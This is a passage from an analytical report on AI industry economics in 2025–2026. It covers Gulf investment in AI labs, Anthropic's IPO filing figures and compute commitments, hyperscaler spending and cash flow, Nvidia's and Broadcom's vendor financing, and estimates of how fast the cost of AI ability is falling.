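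If AI companies feel the same way, a state fund must either offer more than a private investor to get into the best ones or settle for companies that others have turned down. The second possibility resembles the winner's curse in the offshore oil auctions. So far, the Gulf funds have invested in the most sought-after American labs, which suggests that the labs thought the drawbacks were small or that the money outweighed them.

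### Why Anthropic accepted Gulf money

According to Semafor, Anthropic at first ruled out money from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds, then reversed itself. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for national security reasons. A company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares, but the money went to FTX's creditors, not Anthropic.

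In July 2025, WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was unhappy about it. But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and said that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He called refusing to let any bad person benefit "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

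QIA joined Anthropic's $13 billion round later that year, and MGX co-led the $30 billion round in February 2026. EnterpriseAM described QIA as the only known Middle Eastern backer before February, but Gulf News reported that MGX already held a stake. Both can be right if MGX's earlier stake was not public.

Amodei's memo also describes the reasoning behind a cancelling bid. He wrote that Anthropic had wanted AI companies as a group to stay out of the Gulf's largest projects, and that once this failed, it could not hold back alone. MGX now owns shares in all three of the main American start-up labs, so Gulf money gives none of them a clear advantage over the others. Each has still accepted the risks that once led Anthropic to refuse it. The memo is only Amodei's account, and he had a reason to present the decision as forced.

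Amodei also feared that an investor could have influence without votes or a board seat, because a company will hesitate to offend an investor that might join its next round. Critics also worry about giving authoritarian governments a closer relationship with the companies that build the most powerful AI, and about G42's past links with China. Anthropic replied to WIRED that frontier model development should stay in the United States, and that AI could still benefit customers in the Middle East. Amodei wrote in the memo that he would accept a purely financial investment, but thought building large data centres in the Gulf was much more dangerous.

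Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that an ordinary shareholder, such as one with a 1% stake, has little formal control. One special share gives the company's co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally has the power to choose a majority of the board. These rules don't limit the informal influence that Amodei described, but the stock market listing probably does, because the roughly $81 billion Anthropic raised from it in November 2026 makes the company less dependent on any single investor for further funding.

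In hindsight, it is unclear whether Anthropic needed the Gulf's money. By thezvi's reading of the filing, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But it also had roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, and Amodei could not have known in July 2025 how fast revenue would grow. Competition from Gulf investors may also have improved the terms, even if private investors would eventually have supplied the same sum. The decision to take the money is good evidence that Anthropic feared falling behind, but weaker evidence that it would have fallen behind without it.

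### Governments as buyers and part-owners

Governments also buy chips directly, in competition with the labs. In 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, about 50,000 of them for the government's own programme and the rest for companies such as Samsung. The government's share is about as many chips as a lab rents in a single 100-megawatt cluster. Aroko notes that Japan, Britain and India are also paying for domestic computing capacity. Such purchases push up prices only slightly unless many governments buy at once.

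The UAE's plans are larger. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It is the first part of a campus of up to 5 gigawatts. At the ratio of chips to power in the labs' big rental clusters, 1 gigawatt would power about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the first 200 megawatts, due by the end of 2026, would power about 96,000. The effect on chip prices depends on whether the project adds to demand. If OpenAI would otherwise have rented the same capacity in Texas, the project moves demand from one country to another. If the UAE is building capacity that no tenant would pay for, it adds demand for chips now and will later add spare capacity and lower rents.

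Government ownership of chipmakers has had less effect on prices. The American government took a 9.9% stake in Intel in 2025, but the stake gives it no board seat, and most of the money came from grants that Intel had already been awarded. Intel also makes few of the chips that labs compete for.

The US government's demand for 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain chip sales to China affects prices more directly. To keep $10,000 from each chip after paying the government, a seller would have to charge $11,765, nearly 18% more. That would still add little to the gap that export controls have already created between Chinese and international prices.

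Announced budgets are a poor guide to how strongly state-backed investors can compete for chips, because they can bid only with committed money. Stanciuc reports that the European Union's €30 billion AI programme had about €1 billion committed in October 2026.

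## What company accounts and executives' statements show

Company accounts record what buyers have spent and what they legally owe, whereas announced budgets may never be spent. Until October 2026, no stand-alone frontier lab had published full accounts. Google and Meta report their labs' costs within much larger businesses, and OpenAI's figures reached the public only through journalists. Anthropic's prospectus gave the first chance to compare a lab's compute costs with its revenue from customers. If compute prices reflect expected returns, that revenue should cover the cost of the chips. If rivals' spending only offsets each other's gains, revenue should grow, but each new round of spending should use up the profit.

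### Anthropic's revenue and compute bill

In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and earned $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion and earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The quarterly figures are more uneven. Some of the numbers below come from subtracting one published total from another.

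| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | About $9.8 billion | About $1.70 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's second-quarter profit came partly from a compute shortage, so it doesn't prove that compute pays for itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) explains that Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its bill that spring reflected orders from before demand surged, even though it was serving more customers than it had planned for. When demand exceeds the capacity it has ordered, Anthropic buys compute at short notice, usually at a higher cost per unit, and in the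 third quarter its revenue per dollar of compute fell. The company warns that margins may shrink further as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

Anthropic spent most of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on training, research and its own use of Claude. These took at least $5.9 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for running Claude for paying customers and at most $640 million for free access. After the cost of serving customers, the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and fees to the companies that resell Claude, it kept 66 cents. Research, the staff who do it and other overheads cost slightly more than that.

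Whether this is a healthy business depends on how long customers keep using a model. After serving costs, marketing and partner fees, Anthropic had about $10.7 billion left in the half-year, or $1.8 billion a month. It spent about $11.4 billion on research and overheads, which would take a little over six months of such income to recover. The research is an investment with a good return if customers would keep using today's models for two years. If they would leave within a few months unless Anthropic kept up with its rivals, it is closer to a recurring cost that the company must pay for every generation of models.

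Anthropic's own account is closer to describing its spending as an entry fee. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic puts AI that improves AI at the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. But a company might write the same warning to make its spending sound unavoidable, and prospectuses tend to list every conceivable danger because companies are liable for what they leave out.

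OpenAI's accounts look worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises OpenAI's audited 2025 results, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, so investors had to cover at least 61 cents of each dollar it spent. In late 2024, Sam Altman had told investors to expect losses of $44 billion through 2029, according to *How Nvidia is Backstopping America’s AI Boom*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The operating loss for 2025 alone was $20.9 billion, almost half of that. The accounts don't show whether the forecast was a mistake or OpenAI decided to spend more as the potential returns appeared to grow.

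### The loss that used no cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, more than 100 times its operating loss of $693 million. Of the net loss, $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion in exchange for notes that convert into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $400 billion, the notes are worth about $4 billion. Accounting rules treat the notes as a debt, so the company records a $3 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. If the investor had bought ordinary shares, the company would have recorded no loss.

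These charges were $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives net losses of $8.3 billion and $41.9 billion for those years, so without the charges Anthropic would have lost $2.9 billion and $7.6 billion. In the first half of 2026, about $7.7 billion of the net loss came from other items outside day-to-day operations. According to thezvi, the business still took in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in that period, partly because paying staff in shares counts as a cost but uses no cash.

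Companies that invest in AI labs count changes in the value of their stakes as profit or loss. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by the spring of 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that the stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic helped raise Amazon's profit by 38% in the third quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, an $8.7 billion loss on share investments cut Alphabet's profit. Net profit at these companies partly reflects how investors value AI labs, so operating results and cash flow are better evidence of whether AI spending pays off.

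### From $518 billion to $895 billion

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $518 billion to $895 billion, mostly because they cover different dates and different kinds of promise.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, from a draft prospectus, September 2026 | Six partners |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, from the October prospectus | $417 billion of agreements, plus later chip capacity |
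| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware's own sum, October | All deals with stated amounts, including later chip capacity |
| $895 billion | Anthropic's own total, November | All purchase commitments and leases, through 2045 |

The first and third totals can be reconciled. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, lists Broadcom at $161.2 billion, Google at $111.1 billion, Amazon at $110 billion, SpaceX's AI business at $84.5 billion, Microsoft at $31.4 billion and AMD at $20 billion. By the October filing, the Google, Microsoft and SpaceX contracts had grown by a combined $53 billion. Contracts with Nscale and Lambda, which are not on the Reuters list, add $86 billion, bringing the sum to about $657 billion. The remaining $125–150 billion is Anthropic's estimate for more Google-designed chips, due between 2028 and 2031.

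Fortune's total is less clear because sources disagree about when Anthropic signed the $417 billion of agreements. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which relays Fortune's total, says Anthropic had signed them by the end of 2025, while Hindustan Times says it has signed them since then. The later date must be right, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic had only about $55 billion of minimum purchase commitments and about $50 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

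IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that the October filing left Anthropic's own total blank. The company filled in $895.4 billion a week later. The extra amount probably includes some of Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners supply the buildings and electricity and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. UA.News reports $125.2 billion of lease payments for the programme, which is not in Tom's Hardware's list.

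None of these totals is what Anthropic would owe if its business failed to grow. Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft commitments make up about that share, or $431 billion at the October amounts. The $120.5 billion SpaceX contract is much easier to end. If Anthropic gave 90 days' notice as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $22 billion for December 2026 onwards.

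### How much revenue the commitments need

If Anthropic pays $600 billion for compute over ten years, it will spend $60 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, would not cover both that and the company's other costs, which ran at about $31 billion a year in the same quarter. If those other costs stay at that level, Anthropic breaks even at $91 billion of annual revenue. If they grow in line with revenue, as reseller fees do, it needs $110 billion.

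However, the payments will be uneven over time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. SpaceX accounts for about $37 billion of that.

| Yearly compute bill | Revenue needed to break even | Yearly loss if revenue stays at the third quarter's pace |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion (the even ten-year average) | $91–110 billion | $23 billion |
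| $66 billion (the five largest deals without SpaceX) | $97–121 billion | $29 billion |
| $103 billion (the five largest deals) | $134–189 billion | $66 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. Another quarter of 47% growth would bring it to about $100 billion a year, within the first range, and two or three such quarters would be enough to cover the full $103 billion bill. But growth had already slowed from about 145% the quarter before, and the company told investors to expect it to slow further.

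If growth stopped altogether, Anthropic would have time to adjust. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). That would cover the $66 billion annual loss for a little over two years, or the $29 billion annual loss for five years if Anthropic cancelled the SpaceX contract. The money from its stock market listing would extend both periods. Because cancelling would make the money last nearly three years longer, Anthropic has a good reason to pay SpaceX more per chip than a long lease would cost.

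These figures make the commitments look like a large but defensible bet. Anthropic's forecasts could still be wrong, because a price war would change the figures greatly and a quarter of its 2026 revenue came from five customers.

### The hyperscalers' third quarter

The four hyperscalers spent $207 billion on AI-related capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). They plan to spend another $232 billion in the fourth quarter, which would bring the year's total to close to $750 billion.

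Their cloud businesses grew quickly too. The revenue figures come from TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), and the cash flow column comes from Business Standard. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure.

| Company | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46.0 billion | 39% | Negative |
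| Microsoft | $33.2 billion | 48% | Positive |
| Alphabet | $30.7 billion | 103% | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | No comparable business | | Negative |

A year earlier, Alphabet's free cash flow had been $24.5 billion. It covered the shortfall with $28.7 billion of new debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*, 2026). The investment bank Jefferies found that the combined free cash flow of the large technology companies also fell, from $60 billion in late 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Business Today, *AI boom's hidden bill*, 2026). A London research firm expects the four hyperscalers to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 2026).

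Profits have held up better than cash because companies spread the cost of chips over several years. The four recorded $44.5 billion of depreciation in the second quarter, far less than they spent. If they had spent all of the $207 billion on equipment that lasts six years, it would add about $35 billion a year to their costs until 2032.

A company that builds a profitable data centre pays for it before the first customer arrives, so negative cash flow does not show overbidding. The faster the company builds, the worse its cash flow. The three cloud businesses together took in $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, which is a strong return if the revenue lasts and the customers have the money to pay. Google Cloud's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, or 36% of its revenue, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). Anthropic, one of Google's large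 customers, made an operating loss of $1.3 billion over nine months. If labs' bids were transferring money to suppliers, profits would gather at suppliers and not at labs, as they do here, though Google also has more capital at risk and many customers besides Anthropic.

### Where cloud revenue comes from

Some of the cloud companies' revenue comes from other AI firms. ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending hit $102.6 billion in Q3 2025* (2025) reports that the research firm Omdia attributed some of Amazon's cloud growth that quarter to Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum commitments average $11 billion a year to Amazon and nearly $16 billion a year to Google, or about 6% and 13% of their cloud revenue at the latest pace. Google's figure also includes sales of its own AI chips to other data-centre operators. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion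 of costs in 2025. Even if all of that had been rent for Microsoft's Azure cloud, it would have been at most about a fifth of Azure's revenue. Labs are therefore large customers but do not make up most of the market.

Adding up revenue across the industry counts some money twice. Suppose a bank buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's marketplace, and Anthropic records $100 of revenue. At its third-quarter ratio, Anthropic spends $58 of that on compute, which a cloud company then records as revenue. Their combined revenue is $158, but the bank spent only $100. Amazon also keeps a fee. The cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, about $7.8 billion, and fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion. If all of that increase went to the marketplaces, they kept about a third of what customers paid through them.

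The bank's $100 is real even if it is counted twice, but it matters more whether the lab pays its cloud bill with customers' money or investors' money. In 2025, Anthropic's compute cost more than its revenue, so investors must have paid for at least 37% of it. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was nearly twice its compute bill. OpenAI had not reached that point in 2025.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026), a polemical paper, gives a harsher account. Grogan argues that a cloud company invests in a lab at a price it chooses and gets the money back as compute revenue, and that the next investors then use that price as their starting point. He adds that the investor has no reason to ask the lab to economise, because it is also the supplier. This last point is persuasive, and so is his observation that Amazon valued its Anthropic stake partly with its own internal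 assumptions. But financial investors led both of Anthropic's large 2026 rounds. Grogan also wrote that this loop of investment and revenue was already collapsing, yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter.

### From Nvidia to OpenAI to Ohio

In vendor financing, a supplier gives a customer investment, loans or guarantees, and the customer uses them to buy from the supplier. Nvidia's support for OpenAI has taken several forms. In September 2025, the two signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling it "never a commitment". What followed was a chain of smaller but firmer deals:

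1. Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares in the round completed in March 2026. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said that the company uses the money it raises mainly to acquire Nvidia's chips.
2. In August, Nvidia paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy, a data-centre developer whose other investors include SoftBank and OpenAI.
3. SB Energy agreed to build nine buildings in Ohio with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. With limited exceptions, they will house only Nvidia's equipment.
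4. Nvidia guaranteed the leases, up to a total of $105 billion.

If OpenAI became insolvent and stopped paying, SB Energy would look for another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia would cover the gap between what that raised and a guaranteed minimum, according to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026). The cap on Nvidia's guarantee averages about $12 billion per building, so if a new tenant were worth only $7 billion, Nvidia might pay $5 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

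Nvidia has paid nothing under the guarantees so far. *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready, and that the first is expected to do so in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins in January 2028. Nvidia's exposure rises as buildings open and falls as OpenAI pays its rent. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) points out that a landlord can sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments, which would leave the new owner without a guarantee if the tenant failed.

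Before the signing, press reports mentioned a $250 billion Nvidia guarantee for 10 gigawatts. The final deal covers less than half that capacity, but the guarantee is still about $25 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site.

### When supplier money creates demand

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that lenders charged up to 15% on data centres that depended on start-ups such as OpenAI, and 6% to 9% on projects backed by companies like Microsoft. On a $10 billion building paid off over 20 years, cutting the rate from 15% to 8% lowers the yearly payment from $1.6 billion to $1.02 billion. Nvidia's guarantee moves the risk from lenders, who would have charged OpenAI for it, to Nvidia's shareholders.

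The guarantee raises demand for chips only to the extent that OpenAI would have rented fewer buildings without it, when renting would have cost more. Otherwise, it only shifts risk. In either case, it does not affect Nvidia's 2026 sales, because the Ohio buildings will not open until 2028.

Nvidia's investments in its customers can make its chip prices look higher than they are. The analysis firm NewStreet Research calculated in 2025 that for every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI, OpenAI would spend $35 billion on Nvidia's chips. If the shares Nvidia receives are worth $10 billion, the chips really cost $35 billion. If the shares are worth only $4 billion, Nvidia has in effect given OpenAI a $6 billion discount, and the chips really cost $29 billion, 17% less than the price in Nvidia's accounts.

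A supplier can also give credit by letting customers pay later. Tunguz (2026) found that Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45. At $96 billion of quarterly sales, 15 extra days is about $16 billion of credit. Sales to hyperscalers grew 13% from the previous quarter, while sales to other customers, who find it harder to pay upfront, grew 25%. By late October, customers owed Nvidia $81 billion, according to Perera.

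The size of these investments sets a rough limit on how much demand they could have created. Tunguz puts Nvidia's shareholdings in start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips at $101 billion. If those companies had spent all of it on Nvidia chips in a single year, their purchases would equal about a quarter of Nvidia's annual sales at the July pace. The real share is probably much lower because Nvidia made the investments over several years, though each dollar of equity may help a company borrow more.

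Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is more clearly circular. A company created for the deal is borrowing to buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment, which it will lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers any shortfall between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. Anthropic can also pay some of its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, and in any quarter when it does, Broadcom is lending Anthropic the money to rent Broadcom's chips.

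The notes cost Anthropic 9% a year, rising to 13% if it misses revenue targets, so it would pay more when it had less money. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues more broadly that disappointing demand would shrink this kind of financing and force companies to cut capacity at the worst time. Nvidia has the same problem in Ohio, because it would owe the most when AI demand was weak, empty buildings were hard to rent out and its own chip sales were falling.

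Nvidia's Colette Kress defends the deals by citing the strength of the customers' own demand. Fortune (2026) reported in August that she described investments in partners as low-risk and high-reward. Her description is plausible for Anthropic, whose customers now pay it more than its compute costs. It is less plausible for OpenAI, because Amazon and Nvidia, which both supply it with computing power, committed about $80 billion of the $122 billion it raised in the round completed in March. OpenAI would not have needed its suppliers' money if outside investors had been willing to buy those shares on the same terms, but the record does not show whether they were.

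### Too much or too little

On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast in September 2025 that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw a bigger risk in moving too slowly.

There is a standard formula for this kind of decision. Suppose a company must choose its capacity before it knows demand, each missing unit costs it *s* in lost profit, and each idle unit costs it *e*. It should build enough to meet demand in

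*s* ÷ (*s* + *e*)

of possible outcomes. If a missing unit costs four times as much as an idle one, the company should build enough for 80% of outcomes, and it will then have idle capacity about four times out of five. So a company that follows Pichai's reasoning expects to build too much most of the time, without making a mistake.

The formula doesn't show why a shortage is costly. In Pichai's case, the cost could be lost profit from customers Google would have to turn away, and avoiding that loss is an expected return. It could also be search users switching to a rival's assistant, in which case part of the spending may only cancel out the rival's. Google's search revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Business Standard attributes the slowdown to Google's own AI answers, because people who see one rarely click through to websites.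 If so, some of the slowdown comes from Google's spending and not from falling behind. Pichai says AI is increasing the number of searches, including commercial ones.

Amodei, by contrast, told Fortune in December 2025 that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", because one makes money and the other loses it (Fortune (2026) reprinted the interview in June). He has also warned that one bad forecast could bankrupt Anthropic. The formula can explain why his position differs from Pichai's even if they agree about AI. Google can pay for idle chips from its advertising profits, while a lab with no other business might not survive them, so *e* is much larger for the lab. If an idle unit cost Anthropic four times as much as a missing one, it should build only enough to meet demand in 20% of outcomes and expect to run short in the rest.

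Anthropic did run short of compute for a while. Its minimum purchase commitments then rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion by June 2026, not counting leases. Revenue had grown so fast that the larger orders may have been as cautious, relative to expected demand, as the earlier ones. Or Anthropic may have decided that falling behind its rivals was a greater danger than buying too much.

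Executives also have reasons to say these things. Pichai and Zuckerberg were defending large budgets to shareholders, and a rival who believes that Google will spend whatever it takes may be less willing to compete. Amodei needed customers and lenders to trust that his company would survive. Similarly, when Amazon's Andy Jassy said in October 2026 that customers were using new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, he was also forecasting cloud growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet's $28.7 billion of borrowing shows that Pichai meant what he said, but not that he was right.

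### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators in the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Anthropic's prospectus limits what the company will do alone. thezvi reads this to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

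A lab would take this position if its rivals' spending cancelled out its own. The two labs in the earlier example of a $10 billion market would each welcome a joint limit but refuse to limit their spending alone. A lab that expected its spending to earn a good return whatever its rivals did would have no commercial reason to want a joint limit.

But Amodei's argument is about the dangers of advanced AI, which lead to the same position. As in Tan's race model, stopping alone does not protect a lab from a disaster its rival causes.

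Anthropic's purchases in the following weeks do not settle whether it was sincere about slowing down. Its SpaceX contract was worth up to $84.5 billion in the draft that Reuters reported on in late September and up to $120.5 billion in the filing of 26 October, the day Broadcom announced the $63 billion chip deal. A lab that sincerely wanted to slow down could still make these purchases, because it could use the extra chips to serve customers rather than to train more capable models.

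A joint limit on research would also improve Anthropic's financial results. In the first half of 2026, research and internal use took at least two-thirds of its compute. Halving that use would have saved about $3 billion, more than four times its operating loss.

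## What the prices and use of AI models show

Chip rents rose through most of 2026, while by most measures the price of a given level of AI ability kept falling. Both can happen at once because labs' customers pay by the token, and a lab can get more tokens out of each chip or more useful work out of each token. Researchers disagree widely about how fast the price of ability has fallen, mainly because they define "the same ability" differently.

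### From GPU-hours to tokens

The hardware cost of a million tokens is

rent per GPU-hour ÷ millions of tokens produced per GPU-hour.

SemiAnalysis tested Nvidia's GB300 chip on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. When each user received 152 tokens a second, one chip handled 15,727 tokens a second across all users, or about 57 million an hour. That rate is so high that it probably includes the text the model reads as well as the text it writes. SemiAnalysis put the cost at $0.04 per million tokens, which implies the chip cost about $2.30 an hour.

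Suppose the chip's rent then doubles, but a new model that scores just as well needs only a quarter of the computation per token.

| | Rent per GPU-hour | Tokens per GPU-hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $2.30 | 57 million | $0.04 |
| Rent doubles | $4.60 | 57 million | $0.08 |
| Rent doubles and the new model arrives | $4.60 | 228 million | $0.02 |

The owner of the chip earns twice as much, and the customer pays half as much for the same ability.

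Newer chips also increase output. Nvidia claims that the GB300 produces tokens for as little as a tenth of the H200's cost, but that is a seller's best case. SemiAnalysis had no H200 results for GLM-5.3 at these speeds, so its test can't confirm the claim. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work. If rent per unit of computing power rose by a third that year, the hardware cost of a token still fell by about a quarter. If rent doubled, the cost rose by about 13%. H200 and B200 rents more than doubled between January and October, so better hardware alone probably can't explain falling token prices. Either models became cheaper to run or labs accepted thinner margins.

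The cost of a token also depends on how quickly the user gets it. When SemiAnalysis raised the speed to 274 tokens a second per user, the same chip handled only 3,637 tokens a second, and the cost rose to $0.18 per million. A lab can therefore cut its price by serving customers more slowly, and a price index that doesn't adjust for speed will count the lower price as progress.

Cheaper tokens would have lowered chip rents if customers had wanted no more of them. Suppose each chip produces four times as many tokens and the price per token drops to a quarter. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers buy eight times as many tokens and labs need twice as many chips. If it is 0.5, customers buy only twice as many tokens and labs need half as many chips. Rents rose while the stock of chips was growing quickly, which suggests either that demand was elastic, as in the first case, or that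 there were new uses customers would have wanted even without a price cut. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Customers are also giving models harder work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that harder tasks often need more steps and so use more tokens. A company's AI bill can therefore keep rising even as the price of the AI services it bought last year falls.

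### How fast the price of ability is falling

Most researchers hold quality constant with benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. One common benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Epoch AI used to choose a score, find the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and track that model's price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports price drops of tenfold and more between April 2023 and March 2025. A talk on the same research, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gives a range of ninefold to 900-fold a year.

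Models differ, though, in how many tokens they use for the same task. Reasoning models write out long passages of working before they answer. If such a model costs half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens, each answer costs five times as much.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. Among models with the same score, that cost fell by an estimated five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. This estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Across all models, the cost fell nearly half as fast.

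The averages combine very different rates of decline for easy and difficult work. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. The evidence on programming is limited to 19 models, compared with 93 for GPQA Diamond.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of better technology and tougher competition on prices. Any company can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to its running cost. Prices of open-weight models fell almost as fast as model prices overall. After allowing for cheaper chips, they attribute about a threefold decline a year to better algorithms, more than to hardware or shrinking margins. Falling model prices in 2024 and 2025 therefore mostly reflected technical progress and are only weak evidence of a price war.

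*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), an Epoch AI report written with Luke Emberson, gives the fastest recent estimate of the price decline. For each score on five benchmarks, it looks for the cheapest combination of model and reasoning time. The cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, say this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. They describe the trend as lasting five years, but the figures before 2023 are extrapolations, as Tom's Hardware points out in *The price of AI is crashing*.

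In Epoch AI's best-known example, which *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna model did about as well in mid-2026 for $0.0004 per question. That 725-fold drop in under 18 months equals about 80-fold a year, six times Epoch AI's average rate. But the decline seems to be slowing. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, the report found that prices fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. At 32% a quarter, prices fall a little less than fivefold a year, close to the slower end of Gundlach's range.

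In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower fall. Statistical agencies usually track software prices by following each product from month to month. Suppose one model sells for $10 per million tokens all year, and in July a rival releases a better model at the same price. A model that good would have cost $20 in January. An index that follows each model's own price shows no change, while an index that holds ability constant shows a 50% fall.

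Zhu built both kinds of index from 21,024 posted prices. For the second, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one ability score per model and estimated how prices changed from month to month for models of equal ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the first index fell 7% a year and the second fell 40% a year, with a margin of error for the second from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly, so the second index's whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of that decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

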